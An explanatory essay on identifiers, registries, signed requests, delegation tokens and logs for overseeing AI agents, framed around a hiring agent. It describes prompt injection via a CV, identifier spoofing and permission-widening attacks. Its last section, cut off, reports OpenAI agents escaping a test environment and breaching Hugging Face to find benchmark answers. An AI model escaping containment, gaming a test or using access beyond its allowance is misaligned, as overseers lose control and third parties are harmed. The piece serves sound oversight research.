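# Agent identifiers, registries and activity records as tools for overseeing delegation to AI

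## Why anyone would want to count what AI agents do

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction from a person. For example, an agent can book a flight by opening the airline's website, picking a seat and paying, while a chatbot would only answer questions about flights. People and organisations now give agents work ranging from writing software to answering customers, and the agents do it across the systems of many companies. Nobody keeps a total of how much work people have handed over. In 2024 and 2025, researchers proposed tools that might make such a count possible: identifiers for agents, links from agents to accountable people, registries of agents, and activity records that someone could combine across companies.

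*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency the more directly it acts on the world, the longer-term its goals are, and the less people intervene or specify how it should work. A language model with a browser, a payment card and a week to work therefore ranks much higher than an image classifier, which is near the bottom of the scale. Anyone who wants to count agents must first decide how much agency a system needs to be included.

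### A hiring agent and the companies around it

A retailer that receives more job applications than its recruiters can read might subscribe to an AI agent to deal with them. Workday's *meet talent acquisition agent* (2026), a brochure from a large business-software company, describes one such agent. It finds and grades candidates, books interviews and briefs the interviewers, while a recruiter decides who moves forward.

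An agent like this involves several parties. Developers build it; one company may train the underlying language model and another may add the prompts, memory and tool connections that let the model pursue a goal. The deployer, here the recruitment-software company, runs the agent and offers it to customers. The principal, here the retailer, is the organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The job board where the agent looks for candidates and the firm that runs background checks are both service providers.

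The deployer can in general see everything that goes into and comes out of the agent, as Chan, Ezell and colleagues point out, while a service provider sees only the requests that reach its own service. The job board, for example, can tell that something fetched four hundred CVs on Tuesday, but not what happened to the four hundred people afterwards.

Knowing the product also tells us little about how an agent behaves, because each customer runs its own instance, a running copy of the agent with its own history, memory and tools. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare instances to the running copies of a program that an operating system numbers and keeps apart. The retailer's instance might reject applicants with employment gaps while a bank's instance of the same agent ignores such gaps. An instance can also start further agents, for example to check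 references, and these sub-agents add steps between the retailer's instruction and the outcome for an applicant.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues call what is missing here visibility, which they define as "information about where, why, how, and by whom certain AI agents are used". They distinguish it from explainability, which concerns why a system produced a particular output. A regulator could know exactly why an agent rejected one job applicant and still not know how many employers use agents to reject people.

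The gap has grown as the market for agents has grown. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued thirty deployed agents, twenty-four of which launched or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025, according to the index's website. On its autonomy scale, business agents are at level 1 or 2 during design and at levels 3 to 5 once in service. The index covers products, so it doesn't show how many instances are running or what they do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which had more than a hundred contributors from thirteen countries, lists infrastructure for identifying agents and tracing their actions among the research priorities. It also notes that responsibility for agents is spread over developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects, and that none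 of them can make agents safe alone.

### Harms that show only across many cases

Some harms from agents are easy to notice, such as when an agent empties the wrong bank account and the owner complains. Chan, Ezell and colleagues worry about another kind, which they call delayed and diffuse impacts. A diffuse impact is, roughly, one that is hard to observe in any single case and becomes apparent only across many. A delayed impact occurs long after the agent's actions because the agent is working towards a distant goal.

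Their example is a hiring agent that a company tells to keep finding and hiring the people who will contribute most over the long term. The agent screens CVs, conducts interviews, decides whom to hire and analyses how those hires perform. If it is biased, the bias affects who joins and therefore the evidence about who does well. The worst consequences might be visible only to someone looking at the use of such agents across many companies.

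This was a conjecture in 2024, but there is now evidence of something close to it from an older technology. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained about 4.2 million applications made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as appetite for risk, and a model marked each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend" for the position. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications.

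If four employers each rejected 41.8% of applicants independently of one another, about 3% of people who applied to all four would be rejected by all four (0.418⁴). Bommasani and colleagues found 10%. For ten applications, the same calculation gives about 1 person in 6,000, and they found 1 in 25. The calculation is crude because rejection rates differ between positions, but their own baseline, which uses each position's actual rate, also gives significantly fewer people rejected everywhere than they observed. They also examined an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms that did not share a single screening system. There, the repeated rejections matched chance.

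The researchers had the vendor score a random sample of applicants against 495 of its models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But applicants needed to submit about 25 applications to make total rejection very unlikely, whereas 10 would be enough if employers decided independently.

No employer could have found this in its own files, because a rejection at one firm looks like an ordinary rejection. The pattern appears only when someone can follow the same applicant from firm to firm, which the vendor's database allowed because every applicant had a unique number. Overall totals would not have been enough either. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above the 0.8 threshold below which discrimination may be suspected under American guidelines. But in about one in ten positions,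 the ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin, and those positions drew about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

These were scoring models, which did far less than today's agents do. The researchers were also lucky that one vendor held the whole record and gave them access to it, under a contract that expired at the end of 2025. If agents came from a dozen vendors, the same pattern would be spread across a dozen databases.

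### Many small handovers

Repeated rejection is recognisable as a harm once someone sees it, but a broader worry concerns changes in which it is hard to point to any harmful act. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the claim that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation. If machines can replace human participants more cheaply, that need disappears. People in charge at every level then come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist lose ground to those who do not. The pressures also spread from one domain to another. For example, firms that profit from replacing human workers might lobby hard against a government that wanted to protect human work. This process, which does not require any agent to misbehave,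 could in Kulveit and colleagues' view end with humanity permanently losing its influence, and they proposed metrics for tracking it.

Each step the retailer takes can look reasonable. In the first year, its agent sorts CVs. Then it conducts the first interviews, since it already has the notes. Later it tracks which hires stay and adjusts its own criteria, and after that it drafts the staffing plan. At every step, a manager compares the new arrangement with the previous one and finds it cheaper and no worse. After some years, nobody at the company has read applications for a long time, and a manager who wanted to return the work to people would have no one to give it to. The retailer's competitors have done the same, because slow hiring loses good candidates.

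Supervising each agent separately would miss this. An audit of the retailer's agent would show that it stayed within its permissions and did what the retailer wanted, and audits at the other two hundred employers in the city would show the same. But no single audit would show how many of those employers still have a person who reads rejected applications. Good supervision may even increase the total amount of delegation. Casper and colleagues report that doubts about reliability and security are holding back the adoption of agents, so every improvement in overseeing individual agents removes a reason not to delegate.

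There are serious doubts that such handovers add up to a loss of control. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes, Tom Davidson argues that people would still own the capital even if they no longer earned wages, and that the leaders of states and AI companies could ask truthful AI systems where things were heading and coordinate to stop it. Davidson estimates that scenarios in which everybody loses power, even though the AI does what its makers intend, are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Davidson also argues that handing over decisions is not bad in itself, and that refusing to do so could be a grave mistake if the AI is more competent and better motivated than the people it replaces.

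The argument about leaders assumes that an AI system in a ministry or a company serves the person at the top. It might serve the institution instead, and officials nominally in charge already find institutions hard to redirect. This weakens Davidson's case somewhat but does not refute it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the resistance and open conflict that large technological changes tend to provoke. For example, applicants who learn that no person will ever read their letters may organise or sue. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that accumulated delegation could erode human agency but insist that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. People may keep effective decision rights, ways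 to replace the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement, and anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how each of these would fail.

These objections weaken the prediction of catastrophe more than the case for counting. Davidson's most reassuring point is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond as it emerges, but that is true only if somebody can see it emerging. The resistance Jedlička describes could start without any figures, since people react to what they believe is happening, but figures would help people target it better. The objections do change what a count would need to include. If many handovers are good, a high total is not alarming by itself. The number that people could still reverse would matter more, and whether a handover is reversible is harder to log than an action.

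### From one agent to a total

A figure that a government could use would have to be built up from single events, such as the retailer's agent calling the job board. The agent needs a name, so that the job board knows an agent is calling and which one. Someone has to verify the retailer's identity and link the agent's name to it. A registry lists the agent so that others can look it up. The deployer and the job board each record what the agent did. Someone then adds up the records across companies, counting each search only once even if both sides logged it. Someone with authority then acts on the total, perhaps by requiring that a person read a share of the rejected applications. Rough totals can skip some of these steps (a regulator could survey deployers instead), but a weakness in an early step limits all the later ones.

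These tools can serve two purposes that are easily confused. One is tracing a harmful act. Suppose the retailer's agent sends applicants' medical details to a stranger. An investigator needs a lot of information about that one case, including which instance did it, on whose instructions and through which sub-agents. Chan, Wei and colleagues compare the link between agent and person to a car's licence plate and the registry behind it, and stress that the person's identity need not be public.

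The other purpose is to measure the total amount of agent activity, which requires a little information about nearly every case. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest that summary statistics built on identifiers could show governments how far agents operate in high-risk settings, without anyone opening individual records. If three agents in ten carry no identifier, an investigator can still trace the other seven, but a total based on those seven will be wrong by an unknown amount unless someone knows how the missing three differ. Measuring the total may also require companies to keep logs long after the agents that produced them have stopped running, because some effects are delayed.

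Much of the engineering is designed for tracing. Chan, Wei and colleagues explicitly exclude diffuse impacts, such as widespread unemployment, to keep their scope manageable. A system built to their plan might make every agent answerable to somebody without showing how much agents do in total.

Some totals can be calculated only if the records identify people. Chan, Ezell and colleagues note that American futures regulators collect personal information on traders above a certain size so that they can add up each trader's dealings across accounts and brokers. In the hiring data, the number that mattered was how many rejections each applicant received. With agent identifiers alone, a regulator could count how many people each hiring agent rejected, but could not tell that twenty of the rejections went to the same person. The records would also have to identify the applicant, who is not the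 agent's developer, deployer or principal and may not know that an agent was involved.

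## Agent identifiers and how they are checked

The job board needs an identifier for the retailer's hiring agent before anyone can trace or count what the agent does there. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving identifiers to single instances as well as to products. They compare an instance's identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which picks out one particular Boeing 747 and lets an inspector look up that plane's history.

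An ID in their sense contains an identifier and some attributes. The identifier is a unique string, for which they suggest the form system_identifier:instance_identifier. All instances of a system share the part before the colon, and the part after it identifies one instance. The retailer's agent might be hirebot4:7f3a and the bank's hirebot4:c20d (both names are invented). An attribute is any information that could matter to someone dealing with the instance, such as its past behaviour, the contents of its prompt or its relations to other instances.

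For a first trial, Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest a short list of attributes. The ID would include or link to a system card, which describes the system and how it performed in tests, and a database of incidents involving the system. It would also link to the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants. The hiring agent, for example, is the ancestor of its reference-checking sub-agent.

The deployer would reveal some attributes only to some parties. A system prompt, for example, might contain both a jailbreak (text that gets a model to ignore its safeguards), which the job board would want to know about, and the retailer's confidential hiring plans, which the job board should not see. Attributes can also be wrong without anyone falsifying them. By April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 but had not updated the system card since the first release, so an ID that linked to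 the card would have been authentic but out of date.

### When an agent needs a new identifier

Whenever a user does something unusual with a session, the deployer has to decide whether the result is still the same instance. Chan, Kolt and colleagues, who tell instances apart by their user and history of interaction, tentatively suggest these rules:

| What the user does | Identifier | Link |
|---|---|---|
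| Starts a new chat | New | None |
| Reloads a saved session | Same as before | None needed |
| Regenerates an answer and continues from both versions | A separate one for each branch | To the original instance |
| Combines several instances into a composite | New, while the parts keep theirs | To each part |
| Fine-tunes the model (trains it further on chosen data) | New system identifier | To the original system |

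Most of these cases depend on whether earlier events still affect what the instance will do. A session reloaded on Monday keeps its identifier because its history still includes whatever went wrong on Friday. Branches do not share an identifier. If a recruiter asks for a shortlist twice, gets two different lists and carries on working from both, neither branch influences the other after the split, so a complaint about one should not count against the other. Fine-tuning can change how the system behaves in every session, so the part of the identifier before the colon changes. That part also changes when the deployer swaps the underlying model.

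The rules can conflict because software is easy to copy. If someone loads the same saved session twice and runs both, the copies share one identifier under the rule for reloading, but each gets its own under the rule for branches. A deployer could resolve this by issuing a new identifier whenever the session is already running, but deployers do not always know how their agents are being used. A user can paste an old conversation into a new chat, which carries over the history but not the link to the original session. A user can also write a program that sends the same question to agents at two deployers and merges the answers, without either deployer knowing. Deployers could compare a user's inputs across sessions to find such copies, but Chan, Kolt and colleagues think that this is invasive and may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

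When people run models on their own machines, there is no deployer to assign identifiers. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that copies of a model or an access key are cryptographically indistinguishable, so nobody can enforce one identity per running copy without tying each identity to a piece of hardware.

Merged agents also raise the question of whose record they inherit. If one of two parent instances once leaked data, a link to that parent lets a cautious counterparty find out, but it does not show whether the merged agent inherited the fault. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), writing after a workshop with twenty-five people from AI labs, universities, industry and standards bodies, want a protocol that can follow an agent's genealogy and permissions over time and that works for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. They state this requirement without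 working out a method. Until someone does, the number of identifiers will be a poor guide to the number of agents. For example, a recruiter who regenerates an answer creates a new instance each time, while a session that someone reloads every morning for a year counts as one.

### Forged, altered and borrowed identifiers

An identifier is of little use if anyone can type it into a request. Chan, Kolt and colleagues consider three attacks, each needing a different defence.

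In tampering, someone alters an ID on its way from the deployer to the job board, for example by deleting the link to an incident. Most of the web already prevents this with TLS, the encryption protocol browsers use for secure connections, which detects changes made in transit. In ID spoofing, an attacker invents an ID and pretends that the deployer issued it. The deployer can defend against this by digitally signing its IDs.

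Instance spoofing is harder to stop. An attacker uses a genuine ID for a different agent, much as a thief might put a real number plate on another car. The deployer's signature on the ID is still valid, so checking it does not help. The deployer has to bind the ID to the agent's outputs. Chan, Kolt and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard for recording where images and other media come from, which ties a signed record to a specific piece of content.

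An agent using someone else's ID can do more harm than an agent with no ID. If an attacker's agent sends spam under another person's identifier, investigators who trust the system too much will accuse an innocent user, who may not have the expertise to show where the system failed. Chan, Kolt and colleagues therefore advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence. They do not address whether the deployer is trustworthy, and none of the three defences would stop a dishonest deployer from signing false attributes.

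### How an agent signs a web request

Digital signing uses a pair of mathematically related keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only someone with the private key can make one.

A toy version of RSA, one common method, shows how this is possible. Suppose the public key is the numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message "4", the signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. Anyone can check it by computing 16³ = 4,096 and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message. If someone had changed the message to 5, the check would still give 4, exposing the change. An attacker could work out this private key because 33 is easily factored into 3 × 11, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long that are impractical to factor.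 Real software also condenses the message into a fixed-length number, called a hash, and signs that.

The Web Bot Auth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is applying this to bots and agents. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the group's draft of September 2026. Meunier works at the web infrastructure company Cloudflare and Major at Google.

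Suppose the recruitment-software company that runs the retailer's agent owns the domain agents.example. It publishes its public keys at a standard address there. When the agent wants a page of CVs, its software lists the parts of the request that the signature will cover, which must include the job board's domain and the address given for the keys. It adds the time of signing, an expiry time and a short fingerprint of the key, and signs all of this. The request goes out with three extra headers, which are lines of information that accompany a web request:

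- Signature contains the signature itself.
- Signature-Input lists what the signature covers, with the times and the key's fingerprint.
- Signature-Agent gives the address where the job board can find the public key.

The job board fetches the keys from that address, picks the one with the right fingerprint and checks the signature. It can store the keys for later requests. If the check succeeds, the job board can record the address in its logs and set rules for it, such as a limit on pages per day.

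The job board must also record which address each key came from. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key at attacker.example, wait for the job board to store it, and then sign with that key while giving agents.example as the address. If the job board looked up the key without checking where it came from, it would accept the signature and attribute it to the recruitment-software company. The company could not detect this, because the job board would never fetch the company's keys.

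A signature that covers only the minimum does little to prevent borrowing. It is tied to the job board's domain but not to a particular page or the contents of the request, so anyone who observes one signed request can attach its signature to other requests to that domain until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. An agent can limit this reuse by also signing the exact page and a digest of the request's body, but the draft does not require the digest, since most automated traffic only fetches pages. The digest matters more when an agent sends content. If the hiring agent posts a rejection and the signature does not cover the body, the job board cannot use the signature to prove what the agent wrote.

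Stolen keys are another weak point, because the draft has no way to revoke a key. The company can remove a stolen key from its page, but a site that has stored the old list will keep accepting the key until that copy expires, which takes a day in the draft's example.

The job board identifies the agent by a web address, which is much coarser than the instance identifier that Chan, Kolt and colleagues had in mind. If the company signs for all its customers with keys at one address, the retailer's instance and the bank's look the same. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, a draft by Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), would add something like attributes by having operators publish a "Signature Agent Card", a file describing their agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. But Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise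 them. An operator whose agent has a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another.

### Tracing a scam call

Chan, Kolt and colleagues use an example to show how identifiers might help an investigator. A user tells an agent to run a telephone scam. The agent creates several sub-agents, possibly at different deployers, and each one places calls through a telephone service. The service receives each sub-agent's ID, which identifies the deployer and links to the original agent. For every call, the service creates a call detail record (the log entry that telephone companies keep) that includes the sub-agent's ID.

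Some victims complain, and the telephone company notifies the police. The police get the sub-agent's ID from the record of a call. They contact the deployer named there, perhaps with a warrant for its logs, and follow the link from the sub-agent to the original agent. That agent's deployer can then find the user.

The police might reach the same user without IDs. If the telephone service recorded the sub-agents' IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections), internet providers could help trace them. This would take more time and effort, and Chan, Kolt and colleagues concede that IDs may only save time here. A scammer can also choose deployers that issue no IDs, or run the agents at home. The telephone service could refuse to connect agents without IDs, but it would have to recognise that the caller is an agent.

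IP addresses work less well as identifiers. An agent's operator often rents computers from a cloud company, which owns the addresses, and an address may carry a reputation from its previous user. Many bots also send a name in the User-Agent header, but anyone can copy it.

API tokens, the secret strings that services issue to customers' software, are harder to copy but work at only one service. If the job board cancels a malfunctioning agent's token, the agent can carry on at the next job board, which cannot tell that it is the same agent. Even within one service, tokens often fail to distinguish between agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 45.6% for organisations that run agents on shared API keys. User accounts distinguish between users but not between one user's agents. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns in text or images, are meant to show that AI made something, not which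 instance made it. A deployer could hide an ID in a watermark, but a user might be able to remove it.

The scam example depends most on the link between the sub-agent and the original agent, and this link is hard to make reliable. When an agent at one deployer opens a session at another, the second deployer sees only a customer and needs a reason to believe what the customer says about the agent behind the request. Web Bot Auth does not solve this. Meunier and Major give the example of an agent that fetches a page through a remote browser, and both the agent and the browser add signatures. The signatures show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

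### Naming the software or the instance

Many agents access other services through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account with limited permissions and without the password. According to *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), a company that runs agents this way registers once, receives a single client identifier and uses it for many sessions. The services receive only that identifier, so they cannot attribute an action to a particular session.

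McGuinness proposes adding an identifier for each instance. An "attester", usually the agent platform's own control software, would issue the identifier and guarantee that it is unique among the instances the attester vouches for. The identifier would stay the same for the instance's lifetime even when its keys change, because otherwise a routine key change would look like a new agent. When an instance starts a sub-agent that needs its own access, the sub-agent's access token (the credential it shows to services) would also contain the parent's identifier, so a compromised agent could not hide its identity by acting through sub-agents.

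This is close to the ancestor link in the scam example, but McGuinness leaves chains that cross platforms to the trust arrangements between those platforms. A scammer who spreads sub-agents over several deployers would create such chains. McGuinness also notes that if the attester vouching for an identifier belongs to the platform, the identifier reflects the platform's internal bookkeeping. Stronger versions would rely on secure hardware or an independent attester.

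The choice between naming software and naming instances came up at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes a joint session where the groups working on OAuth and on the identities of running programs discussed the long-standing assumptions behind OAuth's client identifiers. Flanagan thinks people in the field have not been precise about whether an identifier names a piece of software or one running instance of it. The OAuth group had already touched on the matter in June, and the minutes published by the IETF (2026) include the phrase "instance identifier separate from class identifier".

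Flanagan doubts that everyone in a transaction needs to know which instance is acting. A service can verify an agent's permission without learning who granted it, and services that recognise the same identifier could use it to piece together what one person is doing. Meunier and Major likewise advise against long-lived, globally unique key identifiers unless strictly necessary.

Both sides have a point, because they have different uses in mind. A website that wants to limit traffic can do so using the software's name, but that name is nearly useless to an investigator who wants to know whose hiring agent rejected an applicant. The job board could record an instance identifier that only the deployer can look up, which would help the investigator while revealing little to the job board. But if the identifier stays the same across sites, the sites can still match their records to track the agent.

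### Whether identity is the right thing to check

Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that identifying an agent does not settle whether to grant it access, an objection that applies to all of these schemes. Meunier and Major accept this about their own protocol, writing that a valid signature does not show who operates an agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

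Otsuka and colleagues take the objection further, arguing that current methods authenticate the container, such as a token or certificate, and not the model, the instructions or the intent behind the next action. An agent can pass every check and exceed its mandate a moment later. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in a CV telling the hiring agent to recommend them, which is known as prompt injection. If the agent obeys, it still has its key and its signatures remain valid.

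One response is to add information about intent. Hadfield and colleagues propose an "agent profile" that could include a high-level description of the agent's goals, and Meunier and Major allow an agent to put its intent in a header and sign it. Stating intent helps a site that wants to treat search crawlers and shopping agents differently. But the signature shows only who made the statement, and a hijacked agent could keep signing its original intent. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest a stronger check, in which a trusted third party examines the agent's history for prompt injections while the agent runs and adds a certificate to its ID. The third party would then see the whole history, including anything private in it.

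The better reply is that an identifier can be useful without predicting anything. Hadfield and colleagues want IDs mainly so that investigators can link an agent's actions to a responsible person or company after something goes wrong. They mention a recent case in which OpenAI's agents autonomously carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators eventually traced the agents to OpenAI, but Hadfield and colleagues expect that attackers who cover their tracks will be harder to find. But such attackers would be unlikely to volunteer an ID, so this reply works only where services refuse agents without one.

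Valid signatures help even less with measuring delegation. The job board's log will not show whether an agent collects CVs for a recruiter to read or decides by itself whom to reject, unless the operator chooses to state the agent's purpose and does so truthfully.

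## Linking an agent's actions to an accountable person

A job board can use a valid signature to tell whose software sent a request, but an applicant with a complaint needs a person or company to complain about. Chan, Wei and colleagues call the missing step identity binding and divide it into two parts. First, someone authenticates an identity, for example by checking the retailer's company registration. Then someone links that identity to an agent or to particular things the agent did.

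Many services already authenticate their users. A bank has to verify its customers, so if an agent moves money out of an account, the bank can identify the account holder. A forum may have only a username. No comparable login exists when two agents deal directly with each other, or for other parties that might be accountable for an agent, such as an insurer.

The link can also break, because anyone who passes on a message can remove a label attached to it. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the person's identity and reveal it when there is good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. They also ask how detailed the link should be. Tying every mouse click to a person is probably infeasible, so a system might link groups of actions, such as everything the hiring agent did for one vacancy.

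The person linked to an agent's actions need not bear all the responsibility for them. The recruiter who started the hiring agent, the manager who reviews its shortlists and the retailer that employs them both could each bear some.

### From a login to a delegation token

To let an agent act for them, a person can simply give it their password or card number and explain in the prompt what it must not do. The service then cannot tell the agent from the person, and the limits exist only in text that the agent may misread or an attacker may override. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a replacement built on OAuth and its extension OpenID Connect, which lets people log in to one site with an account from another.

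In their scheme, the retailer's recruiter first logs in to an identity provider, which could be Google or the retailer's own staff login system. The recruiter then registers the agent with that provider, a step that software could carry out in the background when the recruiter creates the agent. Finally, the recruiter authorises the agent to act. The process produces three tokens, which are small files that a service can check:

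- The user's ID token contains information about the recruiter. The identity provider signs it, as in an everyday login.
- The agent-ID token contains the agent's identifier and perhaps attributes like those Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed. South and colleagues are less explicit about who signs this token, but a service can ask the identity provider about the agent.
- The delegation token authorises the agent to act for the recruiter, who signs it. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, and sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires. It can also give an address where services can find out whether the recruiter has withdrawn the permission.

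When the agent asks for CVs, the job board checks the recruiter's signature on the delegation token. It also confirms that the token refers to a valid user and a properly issued agent-ID token, that it has not expired, and that the request falls within the token's limits. Because the delegation token refers to a specific agent-ID token, another agent cannot simply present it as its own. The delegation token may also include a summary of the agent's goal and an address for logs, which would let the job board record what the agent did and on whose authority.

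Writing limits on an agent is harder than checking them. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "shortlist people for the warehouse job", from limits on resources, such as read-only access to one folder of applications. Ordinary software can enforce limits on resources, even if a hidden instruction in a CV has taken over the agent. Limits on tasks are much harder to turn into rules. South and colleagues propose that people describe what they want in plain English, a language model translate it into formal permissions for resources, and the person approve the result.

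A busy recruiter could easily miss an error in that translation. The agent could instead stop and ask whenever the rules do not clearly cover a request, but people who receive too many of these questions start approving them without reading them, which South and colleagues call prompt fatigue.

### Passing authority to sub-agents

Suppose the hiring agent starts a sub-agent to check references, and this sub-agent engages another agent, run by a background-check company, to look into one applicant. With invented figures, their permissions might be:

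| Agent | Data it may read | Spending limit | Permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring agent | All 400 applications | £500 | Friday |
| Reference agent | 12 shortlisted applications | £180 | Wednesday |
| Background-check agent | One applicant's job history | £15 | Tonight |

The authority delegated in each row is part of the authority in the row above it. Reece (2026) calls this attenuation and argues that each step should only be able to narrow authority. The proposal appears in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, an individual draft submitted to an IETF working group. If the reference agent could grant more authority than it holds, an attacker who took it over could create a helper with access to all 400 applications. The recruiter's signature would then be at the top of a chain that included permissions the recruiter never gave.

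With many existing tokens, only the issuer's policy prevents such widening, and an outside service has to trust that the issuer applied it. Reece wants any service to be able to verify from the credentials alone that the permission was narrowed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review, notes that cryptography can stop later steps from expanding a permission, though a model may have chosen the original scope. A service could confirm that £15 is less than £180 and still not know whether the recruiter wanted background checks.

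Narrowing each permission also leaves their sum unlimited. The reference agent could start twelve sub-agents and give each its own full £180 limit. No sub-agent would hold more than its parent, yet together they could spend £2,160, more than four times what the recruiter allowed. To prevent this, someone has to keep a running total. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that checks a per-transaction limit and an aggregate limit, then sets aside the amount before issuing a single-use credential, so two agents acting at the same moment cannot spend the same £15. The protocol also checks agents against the same record of authority as the organisation's human staff, so a rule about what recruiters may sign for could cover their agents too.

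The background-check company poses a further problem because it is a separate organisation. It needs the retailer's public keys, which it can look up, and a reason to believe that those keys belong to the real retailer. Reece argues that no lookup can supply that reason, because at some point somebody has to establish which real-world organisation the keys belong to. The two companies can rely on that first check in later dealings, even when the keys change.

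The recruiter may also withdraw the permission at noon while the background-check company is still relying on a list of valid permissions from the morning. The company could check with the retailer before every action, but this would be slow, would fail whenever the retailer's system was down, and would reveal to the retailer when and where its agent acted. Reece proposes that services keep a recent list and refuse requests once the list is too old. Withdrawal is more complicated when agents share a helper. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that cancels individual links in the chain, so a reference agent working for two recruiters keeps its access as long as one of them still authorises it.

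The company must also check, separately from the agent's permission, whether the retailer is entitled to the particular file requested. Otherwise, if the company serves both the retailer and a bank, an agent with general permission to read job histories might be tricked into reading those of the bank's applicants. To check entitlement, the company needs to know that no agent in the chain has changed the name of the principal. According to Reece, no widely deployed mechanism lets a service immediately check a whole chain from another organisation while also supporting withdrawal of permission across organisations and records that the parties can combine.

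The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) already oversees a system for verifying organisations. Its code, the LEI, identifies companies and other legal entities, mostly in finance. McConvey (2026), in *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*, reports on a GLEIF paper that proposes a digitally verifiable version of the LEI for agents that make payments, covering who sent an agent, what it can do and for how long. In the first contact that Reece describes, the background-check company could rely on GLEIF's system instead of investigating the retailer itself, but the system would not show that anyone at the retailer was monitoring the agent.

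### Attribution and liability

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies to AI the economics of principal-agent problems and the common law of agency, which governs relationships in which one person acts on another's behalf. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user has not said which methods are off limits, how often the agent should report back, or whether it may hand work to other agents.

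Kolt groups the difficulties under information asymmetry, authority, loyalty and delegation, all of which also arise with human agents. The usual remedies are to give the agent good incentives, monitor it and enforce the rules when it breaks them. Kolt doubts that these will work well for software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no human agent could match. He therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support principles including visibility and liability. Identity binding helps with visibility, but courts still need a rule for deciding who is liable.

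Agency law does not automatically supply that rule. The standard American definition of agency, which Kolt quotes, requires the agent to consent to act for the principal and under the principal's control. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot consent in this sense, so courts would have to extend the doctrine or use other law.

People can know who operates an agent and still dispute who is liable for its actions, as in an Air Canada case that South and colleagues discuss. The airline argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot had given a customer. The judge held it responsible because the chatbot was part of the airline's own digital infrastructure. Everybody knew from the start whose chatbot it was, so a better identifier would not have resolved the dispute.

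Delegation tokens could matter more when the parties disagree about what an agent was allowed to do. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an act can bind a principal if a reasonable outsider would think the principal had authorised it. South and colleagues hope that verifiable permissions will reduce the need to rely on appearances. Such permissions could also help principals escape responsibility. If the hiring agent ordered £5,000 of personality tests while its token had a limit of £500, the seller would probably find it harder to argue that it reasonably believed the agent had authority. Under a related rule in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted, if two parties agree on a security procedure and one skips it, the other may be able to avoid the consequences of an error that the procedure would have caught.

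The token lets a rejected applicant name someone in a claim. Whether the recruiter, the retailer, the recruitment-software company or the model's developer owes the applicant anything depends on discrimination law, the contracts between them and what the applicant can prove. Hadfield and colleagues think that existing law on liability, property and corporations can deal with agents without making them legal persons. They warn that personhood might let people evade liability by shifting it onto the agent.

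### Tracing the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a hard test of attribution, because the agents had left an environment that OpenAI meant to keep closed. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Agents escaped onto the internet through Artifactory, an internal server for software packages, and looked for the benchmark's answers at Hugging Face. Between 10 and 13 July, they got deep into Hugging Face's systems by using its users' leaked passwords or keys and flaws in its software.

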